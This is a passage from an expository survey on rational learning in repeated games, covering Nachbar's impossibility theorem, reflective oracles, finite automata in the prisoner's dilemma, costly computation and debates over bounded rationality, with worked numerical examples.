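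*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, which uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player thinks that the other will cooperate until some round, perhaps forever, and then defect for good, or start defecting earlier if their opponent does. Whatever weights a player puts on the possible rounds, some strategy of the same kind is a best reply. For example, a player who is nearly sure that the other will first defect in round 10 should defect in round 9. Each player's actual strategy is therefore among those the other considers. But the players consider only a narrow set of strategies, which excludes even tit-for-tat.

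### Three strategies and a missing fourth

Few lists of strategies contain their own best replies. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows this with matching pennies. Each player turns a coin to heads or tails, and one wants the coins to match while the other wants them to differ. The two-stage game has the same incentives if Y must pick without seeing X's move, because X does better by matching Y and Y does better by not matching X. When this version is played once, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose by tossing a fair coin, and each has an expected payoff of 2½.

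Suppose the players repeat the hidden-move version, and each gives equal weight to three strategies the other might use: always 0, always 1, and a fair coin in every round. In the first round, each player finds the two moves equally good, and both happen to pick 0. X now gives "always 0" a weight of two thirds and the coin one third. X therefore expects another 0 with probability five sixths and picks 0 to match it. Y draws the same conclusion about X and picks 1 to avoid a match.

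X has now seen a 0 and a 1, which only the coin could have produced. The two moves again look equally good to X, who goes on picking 0. Y has seen only 0s and goes on picking 1, so the moves are (0, 1) in every round from the second on. X expects 2½ in each round but gets 2, and could get 4 by picking 1. More evidence will not correct X's belief, because the coin is the only one of the three strategies that can produce a 0 followed by a run of 1s, however long the run.

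Each player considered three strategies for the other and then used a fourth, which reacts to the other's first move. If both had tossed coins, both priors would have contained a grain of truth. But always tossing a coin is a best reply only for a player who has ruled out the other two strategies from the start.

A longer list can have the same defect. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, describes two players who each think the other chooses an action with the same fixed probability in every round, and who consider every probability from 0 to 1 possible. A best reply to this belief depends on the opponent's past moves, so neither player uses a fixed probability. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that they are the more sophisticated one.

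### Evil twins

Nachbar proved that, in a large class of games, the same problem affects any reasonably varied list of strategies. The proof pairs each strategy with an "evil twin". For X in the hidden-move version, it goes like this:

1. Take any strategy s for X that never randomises. Its evil twin is a strategy for Y that works out what s will do next and picks the opposite. A program for the twin needs only a few more lines than a program for s.
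2. If X plays s and Y plays the twin, their moves never match, and X gets at most 2 in each round.
3. X can secure an average of 2½ against any opponent by picking 1 a quarter of the time. If X's belief allowed X to learn to predict the twin, X would eventually see that s was doing worse than this. So s would not be a best reply to that belief.
4. Suppose that s is on the list of strategies that Y considers. If X's list resembles Y's, and neither leaves out trivial variations on the strategies it contains, then the twin is on X's list.
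5. If X can learn to predict everything on X's own list, X can learn to predict the twin, and s is not a best reply. This is true of every non-random strategy on Y's list.

Randomising does not help X. If a random strategy is a best reply, so is any definite strategy that always picks a move the random one might have drawn. Nachbar assumes that the list contains at least one such definite strategy for every random strategy, and the five steps then apply to that definite strategy. In the version published in 1997, the result is that each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

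Adding more complicated strategies to the lists makes the best replies more complicated too, so they are still missing from the lists. A player also cannot consider every strategy, because no forecasting method can learn to predict them all. For any method, some opponent always picks the move to which the method assigns the lower probability, so the method's forecasts are always wrong by at least one half.

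Players in a Nash equilibrium predict each other and play best replies, so Nachbar does not claim that learning must fail. But their beliefs must exclude some simple variations on the strategies they include, and caution alone would not lead players to such beliefs. So some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain must already exist when play begins.

The 2003 paper shows that the result still holds if players randomise and settle for nearly optimal strategies, and *Bayesian learning in repeated games of incomplete information* (Nachbar, 2001) proves a similar theorem for games with private payoffs. The theorem does not cover games in which a player has a move that is never worse than the alternatives, such as the prisoner's dilemma and both small games in their original form. In the small games, an impatient Y or store has such a move, so it does not need to predict anything.

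Norman (2022), in *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, disputes step 5. Nachbar requires players to be able to learn any strategy on the list, including ones that no rational opponent would use. Norman shows that convergence to a Nash equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play. Lists that meet this weaker requirement can contain their own best replies in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers.

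### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's theorem depends on how a varied list is defined. Two years before publishing their rule for testing hypotheses, Foster and Young (2001) obtained a similar result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* without restricting the players' priors or methods of learning. They assumed instead that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

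Suppose that before the first round, each payoff in the hidden-move version changes by a tiny random amount that only the player who receives the payoff can see, and that the players care only about the current round. If X is sure to pick a particular move and Y can predict it, Y will pick the other one. X could then predict Y's move and would do better to match it, so X's original move was not a best reply. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

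A rational player randomises only when both moves are exactly equally good. If chance has raised X's payoff from 4 to 4.01 when both pick 1, X will randomise only if X believes that Y will pick 1 with a probability of exactly 2/4.01, or about 0.4988. But X's forecast depends on the moves so far and on X's prior about Y, and X's payoffs carry no information about Y's. At any point there are only finitely many possible records of play, and so only finitely many possible forecasts. The payoff could have been any number in a continuous range, so the chance that any of these forecasts equals the required probability is zero, and at least one player predicts badly in every round.

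The proof is longer for patient players, because they might adopt predictable patterns that depend on each other's moves. Foster and Young prove the result for these players in matching pennies and other zero-sum games where every Nash equilibrium uses all the moves. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability one some player never learns to predict and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

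An observer might not notice this failure. In matching pennies, players who always play the best reply to the average of each other's past moves end up choosing heads and tails equally often, as in equilibrium, although neither randomizes. A forecast of even odds would match their long-run behaviour but would be wrong about what either player intends to do next. Foster and Young's result is therefore more damaging to a theory of how individuals reason than to one that predicts only overall frequencies.

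### When the player is a program

Players that are computer programs face a further obstacle, because no program can list all the computable strategies. A strategy is computable if some program can work out its move after any record of play. These strategies can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a prior could in principle give a positive weight to every one of them. But if a program could produce the list, a second program could look up strategy n in round n, work out its move and pick the opposite. This would be a computable strategy that differs from every strategy on the list. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem about beliefs similarly relies on constructing something that contradicts a supposedly complete list.

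Listing all programs is easy, but some of them run forever without picking a move, and no program can identify all of these. A computable player must therefore leave some computable opponents out of its prior. A prior that covers them all exists mathematically, but no program can use it. Nachbar shows that, in the games covered by the theorem, no computable strategy stays close to a best reply to such a prior. Two players who used it would each consider only computable opponents but would be uncomputable themselves, so neither would consider the strategy the other was actually using.

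Nachbar points out the irony that a theory of rational learning might work only for players of limited rationality, whose limits happen to exclude exactly the strategies that cause trouble. But these strategies vary from game to game, and a limit on computing power gives no reason to expect a player to leave out the right ones.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a way out by giving all players access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and others had introduced in 2015. A program can ask the oracle whether another program, given a certain record of play, will pick 1 with a probability above p. The second program may itself consult the oracle. The answers follow these rules:

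- If the probability is above p, the answer is yes, and if it is below p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.
- If the program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible moves, and all its answers agree with that assignment.

With the last rule, every program on the list represents a strategy, even one that would run forever. The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of picking 1 is above one half, then picks 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program picks 1 with probability one half, which is exactly the case where the rules allow a random answer.

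In the hidden-move version, X could ask whether Y will pick 1 with a probability above one half, and pick 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Y could ask the same question about X, and pick 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If Y were more likely to pick 1, X would certainly pick 1, and Y would then certainly pick 0, which is a contradiction. Any other uneven probability leads to a similar contradiction. So each player must pick 1 half the time, as in the equilibrium, although neither set out to randomise.

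A program with access to the oracle can average over every strategy that such programs can carry out, then find a best reply to that average. The best reply is itself one of these strategies, so the average already included it. Every player can therefore have a grain of truth, even in an environment that contains, in the 2016 paper's words, "other Bayesian agents of equal power".

Wyeth and colleagues explain why this does not contradict the impossibility results. The list still includes trivial variations, and both players can use the same list, as Nachbar requires. But it also includes random strategies that have no definite counterpart on the list, so the part of Nachbar's argument about randomising fails. Foster and Young's argument fails because payoffs can no longer be arbitrary real numbers. The list includes programs that may never finish, and the way the oracle completes them can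 shift a player's forecast to the exact value at which two moves are equally good. If chance drew the payoffs from a continuous range, as in Foster and Young's model, exact ties would again have probability zero.

### Players who do not know the game

The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, and Wyeth and colleagues write that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one, using a belief that gives some weight to every strategy on the list and is itself on the list. If players repeat a game they know and each plays a best reply to such a belief, play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up close to tossing fair coins, although a Bayesian never has a positive reason to randomise.

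In the second part of the paper, the players do not know the game. It may be one endless game rather than a series of identical rounds, and a player may start without knowing that other players exist. Best replies are no longer enough, because a player may consider an untried move too dangerous to test, like the entrant who assigns a probability of 0.7 to a price war.

These players instead use Thompson sampling. A player draws one model at random, with probability equal to its current weight, follows the best strategy for that model for a while, and then draws again. The entrant would draw the peaceful model 30% of the time, and enter. The chance of still being outside after ten draws is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, a player who learns this way uses a nearly best reply with probability approaching 1.

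To get this guarantee, the entrant must accept an expected loss of 0.4 when it enters. A player who uses Thompson sampling does not maximise expected payoff given its beliefs, so it is not rational in the standard sense. An impatient entrant bears the loss now, while the benefit comes in later rounds that it does not value.

No program can carry out all of these strategies exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there may be no way to tell how close the latest guess is. A player who had to move after a fixed amount of computing would have no guarantee that its approximation was good enough.

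### Who decides what is on the list

All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road might each ask whether the other will keep left, then keep left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. An oracle would be correct whether it answered yes to both drivers or no to both. If the drivers consulted different oracles, one might keep left and the other right. The shared oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they reach. Under Nachbar's theorem, players need some coordination before play begins, and here it comes from the oracle rather than from their priors.

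The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests a different response, called infra-Bayesianism, in which a model can describe only part of the environment. X might believe only that Y picks 1 at least 60% of the time. In the hidden-move version, picking 1 is then worth at least 2.8 to X and picking 0 at most 2.4, so X can choose well without a complete description of Y. The belief can be true even if Y's full strategy is too complicated for X to model. This resembles applying the worst-case rule to a set of models containing every strategy compatible with the partial description.

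A player can also be uncertain about its own future moves. Wyeth and colleagues apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its later choices from its past behaviour instead of planning them. The set of strategies it considers has to include its own, and they prove that such a set exists. Using the same oracle for every prediction is easier to justify here because only one agent is involved.

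No player can ensure alone that its list of opponents' possible strategies is complete. Whether X's list contains Y's strategy depends on what Y considers possible, and the same is true of Y's list and X's strategy. "All models" can still mean every strategy available to programs with a particular oracle, but then each player's list is complete only if the others rely on that oracle too, which X cannot guarantee however much computing power it has.

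## Players with limited memory or costly computation

An oracle gives players more computing power than any real machine has. Other theorists instead study players who can remember very little or who lose some of their payoff when they compute. These limits don't directly restrict the range of models a player considers, but a large enough loss from computing can lead a player to consider fewer models.

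### Tit-for-tat as a machine

A finite automaton is the simplest theoretical model of a computer. To play a repeated game, it needs a finite list of states, a starting state, a move for each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the opponent's latest move. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, has two states:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
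|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |

The machine's only memory is its current state. Tit-for-tat's hostile state records that the opponent has just defected, but not how often the opponent has defected or in which round. Changing one transition, so that the hostile state always leads back to itself, produces the strategy called "grim", which never cooperates again after the opponent defects once.

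### Counting to the last round

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma ten times with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for a lone cooperator. Unlimited players defect throughout and get 10 each. If both use grim instead, they get 30 each. A player who faces grim, first defects in round k and keeps defecting gets 3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k), or 12 + 2k:

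| First defection | Total payoff | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Round 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Round 8 | 28 | 8 |
| Round 9 | 30 | 9 |
| Round 10 | 32 | 10 |
| Never | 30 | 1 |

Against grim, only defecting in the last round beats steady cooperation, and that takes ten states. As long as grim cooperates, the other machine gets the same input every round, so once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle. To cooperate exactly nine times and then defect, it needs nine different cooperative states and a tenth that defects. If both players are limited to between two and nine states, neither can get more than 30 against grim, so two grim machines form a Nash equilibrium. Two machines that always defect form another.

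The result changes only a little if one player has no limit. Suppose Y can use at most seven states and X can count. X cooperates for nine rounds, defects in the tenth and gets 32, while Y plays grim and gets 27. Y's best alternative is to defect from round seven, but Y would then get 26.

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman 1985) proved a much stronger result, which allows the machines far more states than there are rounds. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact statement. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium with randomisation in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 3 and a thousand rounds, that range would run from ten states to a billion, although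 the theorem does not establish whether a thousand rounds is enough.

A machine with a billion states could easily count to a thousand if it had nothing else to remember. In equilibrium, however, each machine must follow a certain string of opening moves before cooperation begins, which Rubinstein (2018) calls "a password to heaven" in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*. Following this string uses up the states that the machine would need to find the last round.

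The limits change the equilibria only if they are well below the size of the problem. Neyman points out that the number of pure strategies for a hundred rounds, written in decimal form, would have more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. If the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, a machine can have a separate state for every history, and the equilibria are those of the unrestricted game. Below that size, the theory allows cooperation but does not predict it, because many other outcomes are also equilibria. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) extends the result to two-player games in general and shows that, in long games, the equilibrium payoffs include nearly all feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they can secure.

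Neyman's players know the game and maximise their payoffs, but they cooperate because their memory is limited. Gagen's players cooperate in the same game by fixing rules in advance, and Gagen concludes that cooperation shows unbounded rationality. Neither group cooperates until the last round and then defects, because Neyman's players cannot carry out that plan and Gagen's have given it up. The fact that people cooperate therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

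Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, suggest an experiment in which players see a counter with the number of rounds left. If cooperation depends on the difficulty of keeping count, the counter should bring back defection near the end. It should make no difference to players who have bound themselves to copy each other. Competitive swimmers use lap counters, which suggests that even counting to a modest number takes some effort.

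### When every state has a cost

If a model only limits the number of states, players lose nothing by using every state they are allowed. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986) instead charges players a tiny fee in each round for every state they keep, whether or not they use it, in a game with no last round. Players care first about their average payoff and only then about the fee, so they drop a state only if doing so doesn't lower their average payoff.

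If players prefer machines with fewer states when payoffs are equal, the usual equilibria no longer hold. When two grim machines meet, the threat of punishment keeps both cooperating, so neither ever enters its hostile state. Each player can drop that state and cooperate unconditionally for the same payoff, and the opponent can then defect without being punished. Two tit-for-tat machines fail for the same reason.

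Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein found in 1988 that cooperation can survive if the players use their threats at the start. In the version in Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and both players use this machine:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show of force (start) | Defect | Show of force | Cooperation |
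| Cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperation | Show of force |

Both players defect once and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 3. A player who switched to a one-state machine would save the fee for the second state but earn a lower payoff. Constant defection would earn 1 and 4 alternately, an average of 2.5, and constant cooperation would earn 0, because the opponent's machine would stay in its first state and keep defecting.

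Abreu and Rubinstein also showed that the two machines in any equilibrium have the same number of states. A player who knows the opponent's machine can always find a best reply by tracking that machine's state, which takes no more states than the machine has. In addition, whenever one player makes the same move in two rounds, so does the other. The book compares this to two paratroopers, one who has to jump after counting to 100 and one after counting to 101. The second can watch the first instead of counting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' moves must therefore either always match or always differ. Without the fee, almost any mixture of the four outcomes that gives each player more than 1 could be an equilibrium.

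Rubinstein's 1986 paper is stricter, since it requires each machine to remain the best choice after every round. The show of force then fails too, because players drop that state once they have finished with it, and cooperation unravels as before. In the long run, players can only defect constantly or take turns being the lone defector. Players who take turns equally often average 2, which is better than the 1 from constant defection but worse than the 3 from cooperation. Each machine stays in its "take" state until the opponent has given, and only then moves to its "give" state. The players can keep this threat because taking turns uses all the states it needs.

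The same thing happens when X and Y repeat the two-stage game without end. Suppose X picks 1 until Y fails to copy, then picks 0 forever, and Y always copies. If states have no cost, this is an equilibrium, because Y would gain 1 once by answering a 1 with a 0, then get 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If states have a cost, X drops the unused state for picking 0 and always picks 1, so Y starts answering with 0. The 1998 book analyses a similar game, in which the first player can take a safe payoff or trust the second, and finds that the first player never trusts the second in equilibrium when states have a cost.

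Deducting payoff for each memory state a player uses can also create cooperation. In one version of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma in the book, the game ends as soon as anyone defects, and a lone defector gets the original payoff of 5. Defecting in round ten gains 2 but takes nine more states than always cooperating, so cooperation is an equilibrium if the deduction per state is at least 2/9, or about 0.22. Punishing a defector takes no extra memory because defection ends the game.

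Halpern and Pass avoid a payoff deduction for punishment in another way. In their version of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, each machine receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. Defecting only in the last round does need memory, because the machine must count rounds. If payoffs shrink by a factor of δ each round, this defection gains 2δᴺ in a game of N rounds. With δ = 0.9, the gain is about 0.24 for 20 rounds and 0.01 for 50, so even a small deduction for using memory deters it. With suitable payoffs, both players then use tit-for-tat in equilibrium.

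Costly memory can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on what the memory is used for. In Rubinstein's model the cost falls on the threat, whereas in Halpern and Pass's it falls on the calculation that would undermine cooperation. Rubinstein counts two states in tit-for-tat, while Halpern and Pass treat the same behaviour as needing no memory. Any explanation of this kind needs evidence about which mental operations people find costly.

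### An unlimited player against a machine

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) found that when only one player is limited, that player can have the advantage. Their unlimited player faces one who must use a connected finite automaton, meaning a machine that the opponent's moves can bring from any state to any other. Tit-for-tat is connected, but grim is not, because once it starts defecting, no move by the opponent can make it stop.

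The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every connected machine. The player can experiment until it has identified the machine, then play the best reply. It can never be sure that the machine has no further states, but it can test for larger and larger machines at longer and longer intervals, so that the tests don't affect its long-run average payoff. No experiment does permanent damage, because the player can always bring the machine back to a better state. This would not be possible if grim were on the list, because the player would have to defect to find out whether an opponent was grim or an unconditional cooperator, and against grim that one defection would end cooperation for good.

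The limited player can exploit this. Suppose X is unlimited, the two-stage game repeats without end, and Y uses this machine:

| State | Reply to a 0 | Reply to a 1 | Next state if X picks 0 | Next state if X picks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous (start) | 1 | 1 | Generous | Greedy |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Greedy | Generous |

X gets 2 each time it picks 0. When it picks 1, it gets 4 and 1 alternately, an average of 2.5, and it cannot get the payoffs of 4 without also accepting the payoffs of 1. X's best reply is therefore to pick 1 every time. Y then gets 3 and 4 alternately, an average of 3.5, compared with 3 for a Y who always copies. If Y uses a larger machine that gives X a payoff of 4 in only two rounds out of five, X averages 2.2 and Y averages 3.6.

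Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". The machine's response to every possible history is already fixed, so X loses money and achieves nothing by refusing to pick 1 in the greedy state. If Y could change its mind, X might refuse and wait for Y to give in. Y can count on X to understand that refusing is useless, because X has a dominant strategy. Y's weakness therefore commits it to its strategy, and Y doesn't need to announce the commitment because X is good at learning. Y still needs some intelligence to choose the right machine, even if the machine itself is simple.

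In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Y cannot reward X for giving way, so the advantage returns to the unlimited player. Suppose Y's machine repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails in matching pennies. Once X has identified the cycle, X wins every round and Y's average payoff falls to −1, whereas tossing a fair coin would guarantee Y an average of 0. A machine that reacts to X's moves does no better, since X can work out the machine's next move from its current state. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton, connected or not, down to the payoff it could guarantee by itself.

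The larger machine has this advantage only if it is very much larger. Neyman describes a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath about two machines that play a zero-sum game repeated forever. If the larger machine's size grows less than exponentially with the smaller one's, the smaller machine can get close to the fair value of the game by choosing a long cycle of moves at random before play begins. In matching pennies, to beat a machine with n states in nearly every round, an opponent's size must grow a little faster than 2ⁿ, which is over a million when n is 20.

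### Putting a price on computation

The number of states measures a player's memory but not the time the player needs to work out an answer. Halpern and Pass let each player choose any computer program and subtract the cost of running it from the player's payoff. In their first example, a player is asked whether a large odd number is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and giving up pays $1. Under standard theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If computing time is charged for, the player should give up when the calculation would cost more than the extra dollar for a right answer.

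The same reasoning can justify ignoring evidence. In another of their examples, a player guesses a hidden bit, gets 1 for being right, and can first read signals about it. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, reading it reduces the payoff by 0.03, and the player decides in advance how many to read. One signal gives a net payoff of 0.67, three give about 0.694, and five give about 0.687. The player should read three and ignore all later signals, even though they would be just as reliable. Halpern and Pass offer this as an explanation for psychologists' finding that people give too much weight to first impressions.

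Charging for computation can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose a program for rock-paper-scissors costs 1 if it always makes the same move and 2 if it randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and costs less, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching. The problem remains even if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A program that tosses fair coins a limited number of times cannot give each move a probability of exactly one third, because the number of equally likely results is a power of two. But it can come very close, so a near-equilibrium still exists. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) reports that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and a program can calculate all the relevant probabilities.

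The theory can fit almost any behaviour. Halpern and Pass concede that a theorist can make any computable strategy dominant by assigning a large enough utility penalty to all the others. They reply that people do stick to strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort. That is a reason to include such penalties, but they explain a player's behaviour only if the theorist has evidence for them other than that behaviour.

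They also assume that players already know which program is best, and do not count the computation needed to find it. Rubinstein notes a similar tension in the theory of automata, where the player perfectly weighs a machine's payoff against its complexity, even though this is in some ways harder than the original problem. He does not find this strange, since people often think hard about how to give simple instructions to others or to themselves.

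### Deciding how to decide

If it is hard to choose an action, it may also be hard to choose the best method for choosing one, and hard to decide how to choose that method. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether this regress makes it incoherent to assume that a limited player thinks in the best possible way.

Lipman's example offers a player $100 for one action and f(1) dollars for the other, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not. The player knows the definition of f but not its value at 1, so f(1) is random from the player's point of view. Besides choosing one of the two actions, the player can calculate or approximate f(1). The player may not know how long a calculation would take, and so may consider buying a book of algorithms without knowing whether it would help. Each new option adds uncertainty, which the player can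 try to reduce in further ways, and so on.

Lipman looks for a point at which this process stops, with a set of options that includes every way to reduce the player's uncertainty and a description of uncertainty that covers all of them. Going through the levels one by one does not generally reach this point, because a player could plan to do a first-level calculation, then a second-level one, and so on, and this plan belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels, using the transfinite numbers of set theory, and proves that it eventually stops. This requires a limit, which may be infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single calculation can depend on. Without that limit, there would always be more possible calculations than the description could cover, for the same reason that Brandenburger and Keisler's players could not assume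 every set of each other's states.

The theorist does all this, while the player just looks at the available options, including options to think further, and takes the one that seems best. Lipman argues that no other assumption makes sense, because a player who thought one option was best would have no reason to take another. A player can therefore have limited rationality and still decide optimally.

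A drawback of this solution is that "optimally" now means "best in the player's own opinion", which may be badly wrong. Lipman's proof shows that a suitable set of options and perceptions exists, but not how to find it or how a player's perceptions depend on the facts. Also, no way of thinking can remove the player's uncertainty about that way of thinking.

### Paying to examine another model

A price on thinking also determines how many models a player should consider. Suppose X is about to play the two-stage game once and gives a weight of 0.6 to the model in which Y does the opposite of X. The other 0.4 is spread over four models in which Y copies, each for a different reason. X can pay to examine any of these four and find out whether it is true. Without doing so, X picks 0 and expects 2.4. If one of them proves to be true, X switches to 1 and gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. The value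 of examining a model is therefore just the probability that it is true:

| Model to examine next | Initial weight | Probability if the earlier ones proved false |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.086 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 0.063 |

If examining models doesn't reduce X's payoff, X examines as many as necessary and expects 2.8. If each examination subtracts 0.1, X examines the first model, examines the second if the first is false, and then stops, for an expected net payoff of 2.52. If each examination subtracts more than 0.2, X examines none and picks 0, just like a player who has only ever thought of the model in which Y does the opposite. With a deduction of 0.25, X would expect only about 2.02 from continuing until one of the four models proved true or all had proved false, compared with 2.4 from examining none.

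Y sees X's move before replying, so no model of X can change Y's best reply in a single round. Y therefore gains nothing by examining one, however little computation that takes.

The same test applies to Gagen's comparison of probability spaces, where Y considers different ways to restrict its own moves. If Y can bind itself to a rule that X will see, finding the copying rule raises Y's payoff by 1, from 2 to 3. Finding the best rule, under which Y usually answers a 1 with a 0, would add at most another two thirds. If 0.8 is deducted from Y's payoff for each discovery and Y finds the copying rule first, Y should stop there. If X cannot see the rule, Y gains nothing from either discovery, because Y has no better rule than the one from backward induction.

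A player who keeps to one model may therefore be making the best use of limited resources. X would still expect 2.8 rather than 2.4 if thinking took no effort, but X keeps to one model because computation is limited. Telling X to consider more models would be bad advice unless it came with a way to examine them using less computation.

These calculations assume that X knows how likely each model is before examining it, and that Y knows what a rule will be worth before finding it. Real players have to guess, and they could spend time improving their guesses, which brings back Lipman's regress. Lipman treats "think more about the weights" as one more option, with its own apparent cost and benefit. Suppose the first model should have a weight of 0.2, an examination costs 0.1, and X roughly guesses a weight of 0.05. If improving the guess also seems too costly, X stops at once, does what seems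 best, and misses an examination worth twice its cost.

By this standard, almost any stopping point is the best choice for a player with suitable guesses. An observer needs separate evidence about how much effort it takes to examine other models to tell a player who stopped for good reasons from one who never thought of looking further. For example, the observer could make the other models easier to examine, as the counter makes it easier to keep track of the rounds, and see whether the player's choice changes.

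## How much rationality to assume: arguments and experiments

Theorists disagree about whether players who stop at one model belong in a theory of games, partly because they want the theory for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes describing what people do, setting a standard for judging their choices, and giving advice that suits their abilities. In arithmetic, for example, Peano's axioms define the correct answers, but a teacher would not use them to show children how to add, and a psychologist would not use them to predict which sums children get wrong. Backward induction could likewise be the right standard for the two-stage game but predict poorly how people play it.

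### No limits at all

Gagen thinks a complete theory of games should put no limits on rationality. On this view, a rational player can reproduce any result of probability or optimisation theory, and a player whose method gives the wrong value for some property of a game has bounded rationality. Gagen does not claim to know which properties matter. An unbounded player might even maximise a game's Fisher information, which measures how much one can learn about an unknown quantity from data. Gagen argues that nobody can rule this out without a complete theory.

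But if payoffs depend only on outcomes, as they do in both small games, being able to calculate a quantity does not give a player a reason to act on it. Calculation also cannot give Y a way to commit to a rule that X can see.

Gagen also defends the approach by saying that its results agree with how people play. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how loose this agreement is. When Gagen lets players choose how many of the final rounds to leave free, it is no longer stable for both to copy to the end. In the stable combinations, one player copies throughout, and the other leaves at least three rounds free, cooperates until the last round and then defects. In each round of Gagen's version, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Over ten rounds, the copier therefore gets 18 and the other player 21, compared with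 10 each if both always defect. Constant cooperation and defection only at the end could both be consistent with unbounded rationality, so neither is strong evidence for the theory.

### Full rationality as a benchmark

Aumann's theorems assume a great deal of rationality, but Aumann also collected the arguments against assuming it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's paraphrase, people do not search for the best option even in simple problems, and most could not find it in hard ones. Experiments contradict both the assumptions and the conclusions of rational decision theory. Some of the conclusions also seem unreasonable even as advice. This objection is the most serious for anyone who wants the theory to provide a standard of rational choice. Selten's refusal to follow backward induction in the chain store game is an example.

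The experimental evidence needs careful interpretation. In a well-known problem, 15% of a city's taxis are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies a taxi as blue. The probability that it was blue is 12/29, or about 41%, but the most common answer is 80%. People seem to ignore how rare blue taxis are. But in a similar problem about guessing someone's profession from a description, this error disappeared when participants drew the descriptions blindly from an urn. Participants may have understood the original problem differently from the experimenters.

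These objections do not supply a replacement for full rationality. In *Rationality and bounded rationality*, Aumann argues that no unified theory of bounded rationality exists. A theorist who drops full rationality must choose among many possible limits, and each can produce a different prediction. It is therefore reasonable to keep full rationality as a benchmark and relax it only for a specific reason. In *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?*, Güth and Kliemt (2004) also observe that bounded-rationality explanations tend to apply only to narrow domains. But they take experiments with simple bargaining games as proof that perfect rationality cannot truly explain social behaviour, and they want to replace it with a general theory of boundedly rational players.

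Some ways of relaxing the assumption of full rationality need little new theory. Radner (1996) argues in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm* that an extension of Savage's framework can handle rationality that is merely costly, as when a player pays for computing time.

*Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (Aumann 1995), a survey, offers another relaxation by distinguishing "rule rationality" from "act rationality". An act-rational player chooses the best action in each situation. A rule-rational player follows a rule that does well on average over many similar situations. Suppose Y must use the same rule in all its dealings, and in a share s of them X can see Y's rule before moving. In the rest, X cannot see it but picks 1 anyway. Copying always brings Y 3. Doing the opposite brings 2 when X can see the rule and 4 when X cannot, for an average of 4 − 2s, so copying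 is the better rule if s is above one half. A rule-rational Y might then copy even in an anonymous laboratory game where copying costs it 1, without having bound itself or compared any models.

### What to think after an irrational move

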